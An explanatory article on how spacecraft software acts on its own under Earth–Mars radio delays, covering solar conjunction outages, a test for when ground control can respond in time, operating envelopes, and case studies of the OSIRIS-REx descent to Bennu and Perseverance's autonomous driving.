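# AI control of Mars spacecraft during communication delays of up to 40 minutes

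## The Earth–Mars delay and what an operating envelope is

AI control of a Mars spacecraft means that onboard software chooses and carries out actions that ground controllers would command themselves on a mission closer to Earth. Radio signals take minutes to travel between the planets, so nobody on Earth can steer a lander, rover or crewed ship at Mars in real time. Much of the software is conventional code, such as a rule that switches to a spare computer when the main one stops responding, or a program that plans the day's activities. Some newer systems use models trained on data. With either kind, people set the goals and limits beforehand, the software acts within them, and people on Earth find out afterwards what happened.

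The one-way light time is the time a radio signal takes to travel from Earth to the spacecraft. According to New Space Economy, a trade site, it is 3 minutes 2 seconds when Mars is at its closest, 54.6 million kilometres away, and 22 minutes 17 seconds when Mars is at its farthest. The round-trip delay therefore ranges from about 6 minutes to a little over 44. The familiar figure of 40 minutes is a round trip near the top of that range. When the rover Perseverance landed in February 2021, the signal took about 11 minutes each way.

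The communication delay would change throughout a crew's journey to Mars. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay for four missions that NASA might launch in 2039, two with a short stay of 30 to 50 days at Mars and two with a long stay of 300 to 600 days. On all four, the one-way delay starts near zero and peaks at 21 to 22 minutes, between 400 and 500 days after departure. On the short stays, it would be 17 minutes when the crew arrives and 20 when they leave. On the long stays, it would start at about 19 minutes, climb to 21 within a few months and then fall to 15. A crew at Mars would therefore wait at least half an hour for a reply, and closer to 40 minutes for much of the stay. In *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay*, Chappell, Chai and Rucker (2024) note that the pattern depends on the trajectory,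 but the differences among the four missions were too small to favour one.

### Solar conjunction

About every 26 months, the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact for days to weeks, an event called solar conjunction. The disruption starts before the Sun's disc covers Mars, because charged particles in the solar atmosphere distort any signal that passes close to the Sun. *Spacecraft fall silent as Mars disappears behind the Sun* (2023), from the European Space Agency (ESA), reports disruption when Mars appears within 3 to 4 degrees of the Sun.

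The length of the interruption depends on the radio frequency, because higher frequencies can be used closer to the Sun. McBrayer and colleagues cite limits of 4 degrees from the Sun for S-band, 2.3 for X-band and 1 for Ka-band, the highest frequency of the three. Over the eight conjunctions from 2034 to 2049, Mars stays within 1 degree of the Sun for an average of 2.9 days, within 2 degrees for 11.8 days and within 3 degrees for 19.6 days. With a limit of 2 degrees, the long-stay crews in the study lose contact for about 13 days while at Mars. The short-stay crews lose it for 20 or 21 days, about two months after leaving Mars. Satellites around Mars could not relay their messages, since Mars would also be behind the Sun then.

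A relay satellite could close the gap from L4 or L5, two points on Earth's orbit well ahead of and behind the planet. The detour would add about five minutes to the one-way light time, making the longest round trip roughly 54 minutes. The longer delay seems worth accepting to avoid two or three weeks of silence. *Lagrange Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth Mars Communications Outages* argues that planners of crewed missions often overlook these outages, and that these outages may matter more than long delays.

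Engineers already stop sending commands to robotic missions during solar conjunction because a spacecraft could act on a corrupted one, according to *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs the Mars rovers. That year the pause lasted from 28 August to 7 September. In 2023 it lasted from 11 to 25 November, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023). The latest conjunction interrupted contact from late December 2025 to mid-January 2026, according to The Indian Panorama's *Mars is back from blackout* (2026).

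Before each pause, controllers send the spacecraft all the commands it will need. ESA's two Mars orbiters receive three or four weeks of commands instead of the usual one, according to EarthSky. These commands are pre-authorised, which means that people approve them before the pause and nobody has to give permission again during it. This works well for routine activity but badly for a spacecraft already in trouble. NASA resumed its attempts to re-establish contact with MAVEN, one of its orbiters, only as Mars emerged from conjunction in January (NASA, 2026).

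### When Earth can help

A long delay does little harm if the problem develops slowly. The limit is the time to criticality, which NASA's draft fault management handbook (2012) defines as the time a failure's effects take to spread from their source until they irrevocably compromise one of the system's objectives. For each function it protects, a remedy has to work faster than that. The handbook's examples of required response times range from a tenth of a second to one orbit.

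In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues describe the situation as a race between the failure and the response. The response time includes detecting and diagnosing the fault, deciding what to do, and carrying out the remedy. In their examples, electrical faults generally cause a system failure within milliseconds, while a fault in thermal protection may take hours, days or weeks to do so.

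If people on Earth are to make the decision, radio time counts too. The software on board must notice the fault, and the spacecraft must have a radio link before it can report it. The report takes one light time to arrive. Engineers then decide what to do, and their command takes another light time to return. Earth can help only if

**detection time + wait for contact + 2 × one-way light time + decision time < time to criticality**

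The sum leaves out the time the remedy takes after the command arrives. If a valve takes three minutes to close, engineers should subtract those three minutes from the time to criticality before comparing it with the sum.

Suppose that detecting a fault on a ship and waiting for contact together take 10 minutes, and deciding what to do takes 30. At a one-way light time of 20 minutes, the signals' round trip adds 40 minutes, so the whole loop takes 80. At a light time of 2 minutes, it takes 44. Mars never comes that close to Earth, but a crew would pass through that distance on the way out and on the way home. If a coolant leak would become critical in 50 minutes, a command from Earth would arrive 30 minutes too late at 20 light minutes, so the ship would need a response on board. At 2 light minutes, the command would arrive with 6 minutes to spare. If the problem were instead a battery that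 would run out in 10 hours, the command would arrive in time at either distance.

Faster work on the ground would not save the distant ship, because even with an instant decision the loop takes 50 minutes, and the leak is critical by then. For this leak, the ground can no longer respond in time once the light time exceeds 5 minutes.

The same loop takes 46 minutes when Mars is nearest and 84 minutes when it is farthest. The ship always needs an onboard response to faults that become critical in less than 46 minutes. It can refer faults that take more than 84 minutes to become critical to Earth, as long as the link is up. The changing distance to Mars affects only the faults between those limits. That range is fairly narrow, and it would shift if the controllers worked faster or slower.

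Gaps in contact can leave Earth too little time to respond. If a battery starts to fail on the first day of a 13-day conjunction and has 10 hours left, it will run out before contact resumes. Shorter gaps can cause the same problem. McBrayer and colleagues considered a crew of four, with two people on the surface and two in a wide orbit. The orbiting ship could see a northern landing site for an average of 7 hours 50 minutes at a time, then lost sight of it for 16 hours 46 minutes. Unless other satellites filled the gap, a 10-hour battery on the surface could run out before the next contact.

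Johnson and colleagues treat both the time to criticality and the length of the response as predictions with a spread of possible values, so they calculate a probability that the response will finish in time. The six-minute margin on the leak is small if the estimate of 50 minutes could be off by ten, so a cautious designer would let the onboard system act in that case too.

Latency-adjusted autonomy applies the test to each function separately, giving the onboard system more authority as the delay grows and less as it shrinks. On the imaginary ship, the software would gain permission to isolate the leak once the light time reached 5 minutes and lose it on the way home. Its authority over the battery would stay the same for most of the voyage and increase before conjunction. The delay here includes the whole loop, with the wait for a link. A schedule based on light time alone would miss conjunction,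 when that wait grows even though Mars may be hardly any farther away than a month before.

### The Autonomy Necessity Score

Designers might prefer a single number for the autonomy a mission needs. One attempt at it comes from de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, who define an Autonomy Necessity Score as

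**min(1, log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5)**

where τ is the round-trip delay in seconds. The logarithm fits very different distances onto one scale. A delay of one second scores 0.06, a 40-minute round trip to Mars about 0.68 and a round trip to Saturn 0.80. The score would reach 1 at a delay of nearly 28 hours. Over the whole range of Mars distances it moves only from about 0.51 to 0.69.

The paper's introduction bases the score on the ratio of the round-trip delay to the time in which critical events happen. That ratio would be a reasonable measure, close to the test above, but the formula contains only the delay. The leak and the battery on the imaginary ship therefore both score 0.68 at a light time of 20 minutes, although one needs an onboard response and the other can wait.

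The paper's own missions show the same problem. Navigation satellites around Mars and a Mars landing both score 0.585 because both have a round-trip delay of 14 minutes, but only the landing is over in seven minutes. At the low end, de Curtò and colleagues state that a mission scoring 0.06 can in principle route every decision through the ground. But one mission with that score is a satellite constellation that must hand off a fast-moving target from one satellite to another in less than half a second, and its worst-case round trip is one second.

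De Curtò and colleagues plot delay against event time in a separate chart, where a diagonal line marks off the events that ground controllers could not respond to in time. That chart is more useful than the score for deciding what to delegate. A simple way to fix the score would be to divide the length of the loop by the time to criticality. At 20 light minutes, the leak would then score 80/50, or 1.6, and the battery 80/600, or about 0.13. Any function that scores 1 or more would need an onboard response. The published score is still a fair way to compare missions by distance.

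### The parts of an operating envelope

The test determines which functions the onboard system must be able to handle, and the operating envelope defines what the system may do with them. The envelope is the set of actions, states, resources and times within which the system may act without prior approval. A complete envelope has seven parts, and the right-hand column of the table applies them to the invented leak.

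| Part | What people decide in advance | Example: the coolant leak |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Which commands the software may issue | Close the valves on either side of the leak and start the spare pump |
| State limits | The conditions under which it may issue them | Two sensors agree that pressure is falling faster than a set rate |
| Resource budget | How much it may use up | One restart of the pump and a fixed amount of reserve coolant |
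| Expiry | When the permission ends | After 72 hours, unless people renew it |
| Fallback | What happens at the edge of the envelope | Switch off the equipment that the loop cools and report to Earth |
| Record | What the software stores and transmits | Sensor readings, the rule that applied, each command and its time |
| Revocation | How people withdraw the permission | A command from Earth or a switch in the cabin |

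Missions use other names for all or part of an operating envelope. Flight rules, written before launch, specify what a team will do in foreseeable situations. A keep-in zone is a region of space a craft must not leave. Go/no-go criteria are the conditions that must hold before a craft commits to the next step. The draft NASA handbook's list of requirements covers many of the same things: whether the onboard system, the ground or the crew is responsible for each function, how thresholds change with the phase of the mission, how much of a consumable a fault may use up, and what the spacecraft reports.

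That list has no heading for expiry or revocation, and a long delay makes both more important. If engineers see the software do something unwise when the light time is 20 minutes, the event is already 20 minutes old, and their command to stop will take another 20 minutes to arrive. The valves will have closed long before then. Revocation can therefore prevent the next action but can seldom stop the current one. During conjunction the command may not arrive at all, so Earth can end a permission only by having set an expiry date in advance.

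The state limits are hard to choose well. According to Johnson and colleagues, setting a threshold close to normal readings helps the software catch more real failures but also makes it react more often to failures that do not exist. Each false alarm can lead to the loss of science data, spare equipment or even the mission. According to the handbook, most missions accidentally trigger a fault monitor at least once. It advises engineers to consider the worst that could happen if a threshold were two or three times as high, and then if it were half or a tenth as high.

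Some envelopes cover only one change. In the same 2026 paper, which also tests language models on spacecraft faults, de Curtò and colleagues calculate that a Mars spacecraft's X-band link to Earth would fall 1.5 decibels short at the distance of solar conjunction at 64 kilobits a second. Cutting the rate to 4 kilobits a second would restore the link, with a margin of 10.5 decibels. Controllers cannot order the change once the link has failed, so they have to approve it beforehand, together with the condition that triggers it.

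### Fault protection and safe mode

The oldest and most common envelope on a spacecraft is its fault protection, the onboard software that detects faults and responds to them. A monitor compares a reading with a threshold. If the reading stays beyond the threshold for a set time, the software starts the response engineers assigned to that monitor.

The software can often respond to a fault without identifying its exact cause. Johnson and colleagues describe a spacecraft on which an actuator, a device that moves part of the craft, has stopped working. The fault may lie in the actuator, its control electronics or the computer. The software switches to the spare actuator and checks whether it moves. If it does not, the software switches to the spare electronics and then, if needed, to the spare computer. This approach also keeps the number of cases manageable. For NASA's Space Launch System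 rocket, engineers identified more than 16,000 ways something could fail. These led to about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission, which the engineers reduced to a little over 100 cases for analysis.

None of this helps if the software is wrong. After NASA lost Mars Observer, analysts found that nobody had tested its fault protection software on the actual spacecraft before launch.

When a specific remedy fails or none exists, fault protection usually puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state in which it maintains power, temperature and contact with Earth and waits for instructions. The handbook describes this as a change of goal, in which the spacecraft gives up some objectives to preserve itself. It also requires that the fault that triggers safe mode cannot make safe mode unsafe. Safe mode lengthens the time to criticality, so a fault that would have destroyed the spacecraft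 within minutes can wait for days, long enough for controllers on Earth to help.

A spacecraft can wait for instructions from Earth only if it has a stable state to wait in, and during a landing there is none. The descent to Mars takes about seven minutes, half as long as a 14-minute round trip for a radio signal, and the lander keeps falling even if its computer isn't ready. An orbit-insertion burn has a similar deadline. The engine must slow the craft during its short time near the planet, or the craft will fly past.

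Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical probe. If its computers fail during the cruise to the planet, a restart followed by safe mode works for 95% of detected failures. The figure is 92% while the probe is gathering science data and zero during orbit insertion, because the restart takes longer than the craft can go without control. These percentages are assumptions used to illustrate a method of calculation, though the zero follows from the timing. The probe normally runs one response at a time so that responses cannot interfere with each other. During orbit insertion it runs every possible response at once, and its designers accept the risk of interference.

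The two kinds of protection are usually called fail-safe and fail-operational. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by stopping in a harmless state, while a fail-operational one keeps working. According to the handbook, most critical events, including orbit insertion, are expected to need fail-operational protection. A crewed ship needs more of it than a robotic one because, as McBrayer and colleagues observe, robotic craft can stand down during conjunction but a crew's activities must continue. *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control*, a thesis by Grace, examines how the delay also makes it harder for mission control to work as part of the crew's team. A craft cannot stop and wait for Earth during a landing or an insertion burn, so its fallback must be either another way to finish the manoeuvre or a way to abandon it that leaves the craft intact. People have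 to choose that fallback before the manoeuvre begins.

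## OSIRIS-REx at asteroid Bennu: permission to touch down or back away

In October 2020, NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft descended to Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across, touched it for about six seconds to collect rock and dust, and left again. The communication delay was much the same as for a Mars spacecraft, though Bennu is nowhere near Mars. OSIRIS-REx was about 333 million kilometres from Earth that day, and *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* (Enos, 2020) gives the one-way light time as about 18.5 minutes. (TAG stands for touch-and-go.) The mission's managers had approved the whole descent beforehand, along with the conditions under which the spacecraft would abandon it.

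Controllers on Earth could not have steered the descent, because the final approach took 22 minutes and a radio round trip took 37. To stop the spacecraft before it touched the surface, they would have had to send the command at least 18.5 minutes before contact. The newest data they had at that moment would have left the spacecraft 37 minutes before contact, when the final approach had not begun. The link also carried only 40 bits a second during the descent, because the spacecraft's large antenna pointed away from Earth.

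### A site smaller than the landing error

Engineers designed the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. They expected to find many safe sites that large because telescope measurements of how quickly Bennu warms and cools had suggested wide stretches of fine, beach-like material. When the spacecraft arrived in late 2018, its cameras showed boulders almost everywhere, some as big as buildings. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, report that no hazard-free site had a radius above 8 metres. Burns and Lauretta (2025), the mission's project manager and lead scientist, put the maximum at 4 metres in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points*.

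The navigation team first estimated how accurately the spacecraft could touch down. It used a Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates the descent many times with slightly different errors in the starting position, engine burns and navigation, and records each touchdown point. Estimates made before launch were deliberately pessimistic and even allowed for a failed thruster. When the team used errors based on the spacecraft's performance in flight and accounted for a better navigation system, the predicted landing error fell from 17–20 metres to 5.7–8.1 metres, depending on the site. These are three-sigma figures, meaning that nearly all touchdowns should fall within that distance of the target.

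The original plan relied on lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Lidar could measure height well but could not directly detect sideways drift, and large boulders under the flight path would have made its readings jump. The team switched to Natural Feature Tracking, a camera-based system that engineers had added as a backup during development because the lidar was behind schedule.

### How Natural Feature Tracking finds its position

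Natural Feature Tracking compares camera images with predictions of how the surface should look. Before the descent, the team used survey images to build terrain models of patches of Bennu's surface, then stored a catalogue of them on board. During the descent, the software takes a new image and renders each catalogued feature as it should look from the spacecraft's estimated position. It then searches the new image for a match. If the feature isn't where it was expected, the difference shows how far off the estimated position is.

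A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with imperfect measurements, uses these differences to correct the estimated position and speed. It also tracks the uncertainty in both, which mattered later in the descent. The system is conventional software, with no model trained on data.

*Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models* (2022) found that the catalogue's models needed to include differences in brightness across the surface, as well as the shape of the terrain, for reliable matches. According to *The Use of Digital Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking* (2022), the team built separate, high-resolution models of the sampling site from lidar scans to predict when and where the spacecraft would make contact.

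### Drawing the hazard map

Even with these improvements, the predicted landing error at Nightingale, the site the mission eventually chose, was 8.12 metres, at least as large as the safe area. But the spacecraft could predict its landing point much more accurately than it could control it. Berry and colleagues expected the software to predict the contact point to within 1.27 metres by the end of the descent. The spacecraft could therefore aim for a small site, check late in the descent whether it would touch down on a safe part, and back away if not. After the spacecraft reached Bennu, engineers wrote this check and sent it up as a software patch.

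The check needed a map of the places where contact would be dangerous. Touchdown simulations showed that the spacecraft might tip by up to 25 degrees before its thrusters lifted it away. The team therefore marked a spot as hazardous if a spacecraft tilted that far could strike a boulder or a slope as it tipped or as it left.

The software does not treat the predicted contact point as a single dot on this map. It spreads the prediction over an area, with the highest probability in the middle, and adds up the probability that falls on hazardous ground:

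**P(unsafe contact) = ∬ p(x, y) dx dy, taken over the hazardous areas**

The spacecraft backs away if the probability density of touching down at each point, p(x, y), adds up to more than a preset threshold over hazardous ground. Suppose the threshold were 2% and the most likely contact point were on safe ground, but 3% of the probability lay over a nearby boulder. The spacecraft would back away, although it would probably have landed safely.

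The mission required the chance of unsafe contact to be no more than 1%. To leave some margin, Berry and colleagues set the threshold for each site so that the total chance across the site was 0.5%. They could change the threshold without redesigning the software. A lower threshold would have made contact safer but caused more unnecessary retreats, the same trade-off engineers face with fault monitors.

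They defined the chance of success as

**P(success) = 1 − P(backing away) − P(unsafe contact)**

Burns and Lauretta put the chance of backing away at Nightingale at less than 8%. With a 0.5% chance of unsafe contact, the spacecraft had at least a 91.5% chance of touching down safely on its first attempt. That figure does not account for whether it would collect enough material. The early estimates also covered only the danger of tipping or hitting something on the way out, and Berry and colleagues warned that the odds might be lower because of rocks that could damage the sampling head.

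### The human decisions

Before launch, the mission named four decisions that its managers would make through a formal process: where to sample, whether to go ahead with the rehearsals and the descent, when to stow the sample, and whether to release the capsule at Earth. Lauretta was responsible for the science, the budget and the schedule, and Burns for the safety of the spacecraft. The head of NASA's science directorate also had to agree to each decision.

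The two finalist sites were Nightingale and Osprey. Nightingale had more fine-grained material, so a touchdown there was more likely to collect the required 60 grams, but the spacecraft was about ten times less likely to back away at Osprey. Most of the board advising Burns and Lauretta preferred Nightingale. A minority argued that almost any touchdown would collect enough, and that the models favouring Nightingale relied on assumptions about the ground that nobody could check. Burns and Lauretta chose Nightingale, and NASA agreed.

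The ability to back away made that choice easier to defend. A retreat would delay the mission, but the spacecraft would survive and could try again. It carried enough nitrogen to stir up the surface on three attempts. How much delay to risk for a better sample depended on the mission's purpose, so that decision belonged to people rather than the software.

The team then rehearsed most of the descent at Bennu itself. On 14 April 2020, the spacecraft flew as far as the first of the two burns that would aim it at the surface, and on 11 August it flew through both. The managers had planned to decide on the descent before the first rehearsal, but they waited until afterwards to see how Natural Feature Tracking performed. The software matched the features in its catalogue and corrected the burn slightly towards the target. Its predicted contact point was 2.6 metres from the centre.

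Controllers planned to send the final commands on 19 October and, the next morning, permission to start, according to a status report from the OSIRIS-REx mission (2020). Footage from NASA (2020) shows them giving the final "go" at 7:29 a.m. in Colorado. This was the last human decision before the spacecraft touched Bennu more than eight hours later.

### The descent

The times below come from the OSIRIS-REx mission's plan for the day, *TAG Sample Collection* (2020). The heights come from Enos and from Berry and colleagues.

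| Time before contact | Height above the surface | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 21 min | About 760 m | The spacecraft fires its thrusters and leaves orbit |
| 22 min | 125 m | The Checkpoint burn turns its path down towards the site |
| 11 min | 50 m | The Matchpoint burn slows the descent and matches Bennu's rotation |
| About 1 min | 5 m | The software checks the predicted contact point against the hazard map |
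| 0 | 0 m | The sampling head touches the surface |

Just before Checkpoint, the software used its latest position estimate to adjust the Checkpoint and Matchpoint burns. Until the Checkpoint burn, the spacecraft was on a path that would miss the asteroid, so it would be safe if the burn failed. The most important check came after Matchpoint, because the spacecraft was then falling freely and would hit the surface unless it fired its thrusters.

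At a height of 5 metres, OSIRIS-REx was descending at 10 centimetres a second and was about 50 seconds from contact. The chance of unsafe contact was below the threshold for backing away, so the spacecraft continued its descent. Controllers received confirmation of the touchdown at 6:08 p.m. Eastern time, according to NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Tags Asteroid Bennu Videos*. By then, the spacecraft had been moving away from Bennu for about 18 minutes.

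OSIRIS-REx touched down within 1 metre of its target. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports that it also landed within 3.5 centimetres and 1.4 seconds of the place and time its software had predicted. This is strong evidence that the navigation worked, but a single descent is much weaker evidence that the estimated risks were right. The predicted point was also safe, so the hazard check never had to turn the spacecraft back.

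### What the map had not foreseen

The sampling head first struck a rock about 20 centimetres long and tilted by about 7 degrees, according to Walsh, Ballouz and colleagues (2022), in *Near-zero cohesion and loose packing of Bennu’s near subsurface*. The rock was already visible in the terrain models, but the ground resisted surprisingly little. Before the nitrogen fired, the force on the spacecraft never exceeded 10 to 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1 to 1.5 litres of water on Earth. Walsh and colleagues concluded that the grains barely stick together and that the top layer is about half as dense as the asteroid as a whole.

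Burns and Lauretta report that the head sank nearly half a metre into Bennu. The hazard map showed where the boulders were but not how firm the ground was. This gap did not endanger the spacecraft, because the retreat did not depend on firm ground. The sequence limited contact to a few seconds, and engineers had made the departure burn strong enough to escape Bennu's gravity in the worst contact scenarios they considered.

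People had time to respond to the next problem. Two days later, images showed that a rock had wedged open a flap in the sampling head and that material was leaking out whenever the arm moved. The managers had agreed beforehand to favour stowing the sample if a measurement showed more than 80 grams, since they would then be over 90% confident of having at least 60 grams. But measuring it required spinning the spacecraft with its arm extended, which would have spilled more, so they cancelled the measurement and stowed the sample straight away. The capsule later brought 121.6 grams to Earth.

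Software that followed the agreed procedure would have carried out the spin. The managers could see that the procedure no longer served its purpose, and the leak was slow enough to give them time to change the plan.

### Why this envelope was workable

The software could make some adjustments to its burns, but its final decision was whether to continue or back away. People had already chosen the site and the acceptable risk. The limit for backing away depended on the spacecraft's position, which it could measure with a known margin of error. A limit based on the firmness of the ground would have been useless because nobody knew how to measure that before contact.

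Bennu's gravity was so weak that the spacecraft could get away with a burn that changed its speed by 70 centimetres a second, which is slower than walking pace. The weak gravity also let the team rehearse the approach and return the spacecraft to a safe distance, whereas a spacecraft landing on Mars can neither rehearse its descent nor back away.

Preparing the envelope took far longer than using it. *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, describes nearly two years of work around Bennu, with almost 38,000 navigation images and more than 300 updates to the spacecraft's predicted path. At its peak, navigation needed the equivalent of more than 35 full-time staff. This much preparation is realistic for a planned descent to one site, but not for every fault that might occur on a long voyage.

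### More autonomy at Apophis

The spacecraft, renamed OSIRIS-APEX, is now on its way to another asteroid, Apophis. It is due to arrive in 2029, shortly after Apophis passes close to Earth. *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis* (Moreau, Adam and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to use Natural Feature Tracking for most of the scientific observations there. OSIRIS-REx relied on it only for the few hours of the sampling descent.

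At Bennu, the spacecraft sent images to Earth, the team calculated its path, and controllers sent an update about 24 hours later. After a manoeuvre, an updated path could take 48 hours to come into use. At Apophis, the onboard software would update the path every two or three hours. Apophis takes about 30 hours to rotate, compared with 4.3 for Bennu, so the spacecraft needs to make short observations throughout the day and point its instruments accurately each time. In a simulation of one mapping phase, the spacecraft mapped 82% of the surface with onboard updates but only 42% with two updates a week from Earth, against a goal of 70%.

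The reasons for the change are the work on the ground, which causes most of the delay, and the mission's budget, which is about two-thirds of what OSIRIS-REx had for the equivalent work. Light time is not the reason. During the main part of the mission, the spacecraft will never be farther from Earth than the Sun is, so the one-way light time will stay below about 8.3 minutes, less than half of what it was during the Bennu descent.

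The team could study one planned descent in detail at Bennu, but at Apophis the software would be used more widely, and its own position estimates would determine where the spacecraft points. Moreau and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to analyse the safety of each activity beforehand. They were considering changes to the fault protection, and they planned to keep sending a predicted path from Earth each week as a backup.

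The spacecraft has less authority in one respect on its second mission, APEX. Entering safe mode near Bennu could have nudged OSIRIS-REx onto a path that hit the asteroid within 12 hours, while the team might have needed 24 hours or more to notice. The spacecraft therefore had standing permission to fire its engine and drift away towards the Sun, but planners had to prepare a way back to Bennu for every phase of the mission. The APEX team dropped this automatic burn because it was willing to accept more risk on a second mission and judged the risk of a collision to be negligible, since the spacecraft had entered safe mode only once since its launch in 2016.

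## Perseverance's driving on Mars, including routes planned by a generative model

Perseverance, the car-sized rover that landed in Jezero Crater, needs an envelope for every drive, and its planners revise part of it each time. OSIRIS-REx used its envelope once, after nearly two years of work around Bennu. By 14 June 2026, Perseverance had driven 42.195 kilometres, the length of a marathon, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026).

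### A driving day

The day on Earth starts with an analyst reviewing the results of the previous drive. The analyst checks whether a fault stopped the rover early, whether all its wheels are on the ground and whether the latest pictures show a hazard nearby, then gives a "go" or "no-go" for more driving. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues describe this routine in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, which covers a month in early 2022 when the rover drove 5 kilometres to the remains of an ancient river delta.

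Engineers called rover planners then draw the route. They choose the exact path for the first stretch, up to 30 metres, because they have pictures of it that the rover took from its current position. Farther out, they rely mainly on images from orbit. They place waypoints there up to about 120 metres apart and let Autonav, the rover's self-driving software, choose the path between them. They also mark areas where the rover may or may not go. A program turns the drawing into commands, which the team checks and sends to Mars.

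The rover usually sets off late in the morning, once its wheel motors are warm, though the exact time depends on an onboard scheduler described in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). The rover takes a pair of pictures about once a metre. Its software works out the shape of the ground from each pair, compares possible paths and picks one that avoids rocks and steep slopes. The rover generally has to stop for radio contact, and it stops for the day before the Sun gets low enough to shine into its cameras. In the 2022 campaign, planners never had more than four and a quarter hours a day for driving.

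After the drive, the rover transmits its path, its final position and new pictures. The planners see them on their next shift, if the data arrive in time. People therefore usually respond to the rover's actions about a day later, and this delay depends much more on radio passes and working hours than on the signal's travel time. A plan made on Friday covers three Martian days.

Planners can extend a drive without knowing where the rover is. In April 2022, the times of day on Earth and Mars were misaligned, so results were arriving after the planning shift had ended. The team sent the previous day's commands again with extra waypoints at the end. The rover had stored which leg of the route it had reached, so it continued from there. It drove 699.9 metres over three days. When the planners approved the third day's driving, they had seen the results of the first day but not the second.

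They could do this because a rover can stop almost anywhere. During the same campaign, a software bug reset the computer mid-drive and put the rover into standby. The mission lost the other two drives in that weekend's plan and spent two more days recovering, but the rover was unharmed.

### Two figures for autonomous driving

In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues sort all of Perseverance's driving up to 11 December 2025 into modes, which differ in what the rover may do with its own map of the ground.

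| Drive mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Maps the ground and steers around hazards and marked zones | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
| GUARDED | Maps the ground and stops if there is a hazard on its path | 257 m | 0.61% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers around marked keep-out zones only | 0 m | 0% |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.42% |

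The text of the same paper puts autonomous driving at over 90%, although the table gives only about 75% for the full avoidance mode. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, an earlier paper by much the same team (Verma, Maimone and colleagues), explains the gap. It also counts a drive as autonomous if the rover was in GUARDED mode, or in UNGUARDED mode with mapping switched on. By September 2024, AVOID_ALL accounted for 75.08% of the distance, GUARDED for 0.61% and UNGUARDED with mapping for 15.31%, a total of 91%.

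In UNGUARDED mode, the rover follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any map it makes. The 90% figure therefore measures how often the software was mapping the terrain, and the 75% figure measures how often it could choose the route. The 75% figure is the better measure of how much people delegated. Loupia (2026) writes in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that the rover covers nearly all its journeys without direct human intervention. This is true in the sense that nobody intervenes during a drive, but planners still chose the path for about a quarter of the distance.

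Planners used autonomous driving much less on the earlier rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity because it could make them four to ten times slower. Those three rovers drove autonomously for less than 7% of their total distance. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can analyse the ground while it moves. It averages 93 metres an hour in AVOID_ALL mode and 82 in UNGUARDED. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, a record for one day, and Autonav chose the route for 403 of them. The drive took about 4 hours 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

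### Zones that change size

Autonav recognises hazards by their shape. It can detect a large rock or a steep slope but, according to NASA, not sand, so planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. They do the same for things the rover must not run over, such as the sample tubes it has left on the ground, and draw keep-in zones around areas they consider safe.

Planners draw these zones on a map made from orbit, and the rover's estimate of its position on that map gets worse as it drives. To allow for the error, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones. Eventually the rover may find no permitted route and stop.

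In March 2022, Perseverance's route ran through a narrow gap between two crater rims. Planners had put keep-out zones over both rims to stop the rover driving into a crater. The zones expanded as the rover's position error grew, and after about 470 metres of driving over three days, they blocked the gap. The rover stopped, as the planners had expected. They used new pictures to correct its position, and it drove through.

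The distance the rover may drive shrinks as its position becomes more uncertain. This partly serves the purpose of an expiry date, but the limit depends on uncertainty rather than time, so a rover with a more precise position estimate can go farther.

### Tilt, slip and yaw

Perseverance has two tilt limits. One is the steepest ground Autonav may include in a route. The other is 25 degrees, the tilt at which the rover must stop. The software checks motion sensor readings against this second limit eight times a second.

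Engineers first set the planning limit at 16 degrees, based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. That limit worked for three years on the fairly flat crater floor. From 20 March to 24 May 2024, Perseverance crossed rougher ground where Autonav repeatedly failed to find a permitted path. Planners had to choose the whole route from what they could see in the rover's pictures. Their 35 drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives with Autonav.

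The team raised the planning limit to 20 degrees of tilt in April and to 24 in August, after thousands of simulated drives showed that the rover would still be safe. The team kept the stopping limit at 25, so the gap between the two limits has narrowed from 9 degrees to 1. A small error in the terrain map is now more likely to end a drive early.

Slip is the share of a wheel's travel that does not move the rover. At 60% slip, a metre of wheel travel moves it 40 centimetres. Autonav's usual limit was 60%, but the team planned to allow up to 80% in some areas from October 2024. To do this safely, the team also had to change the software's predictions. Autonav uses a table of expected slip at each tilt to calculate where the wheels could be after the next metre or so, and checks that whole area for drops and rocks. If planners expect more slip, Autonav checks a larger area, so the higher slip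 limit comes with a more cautious check of the ground.

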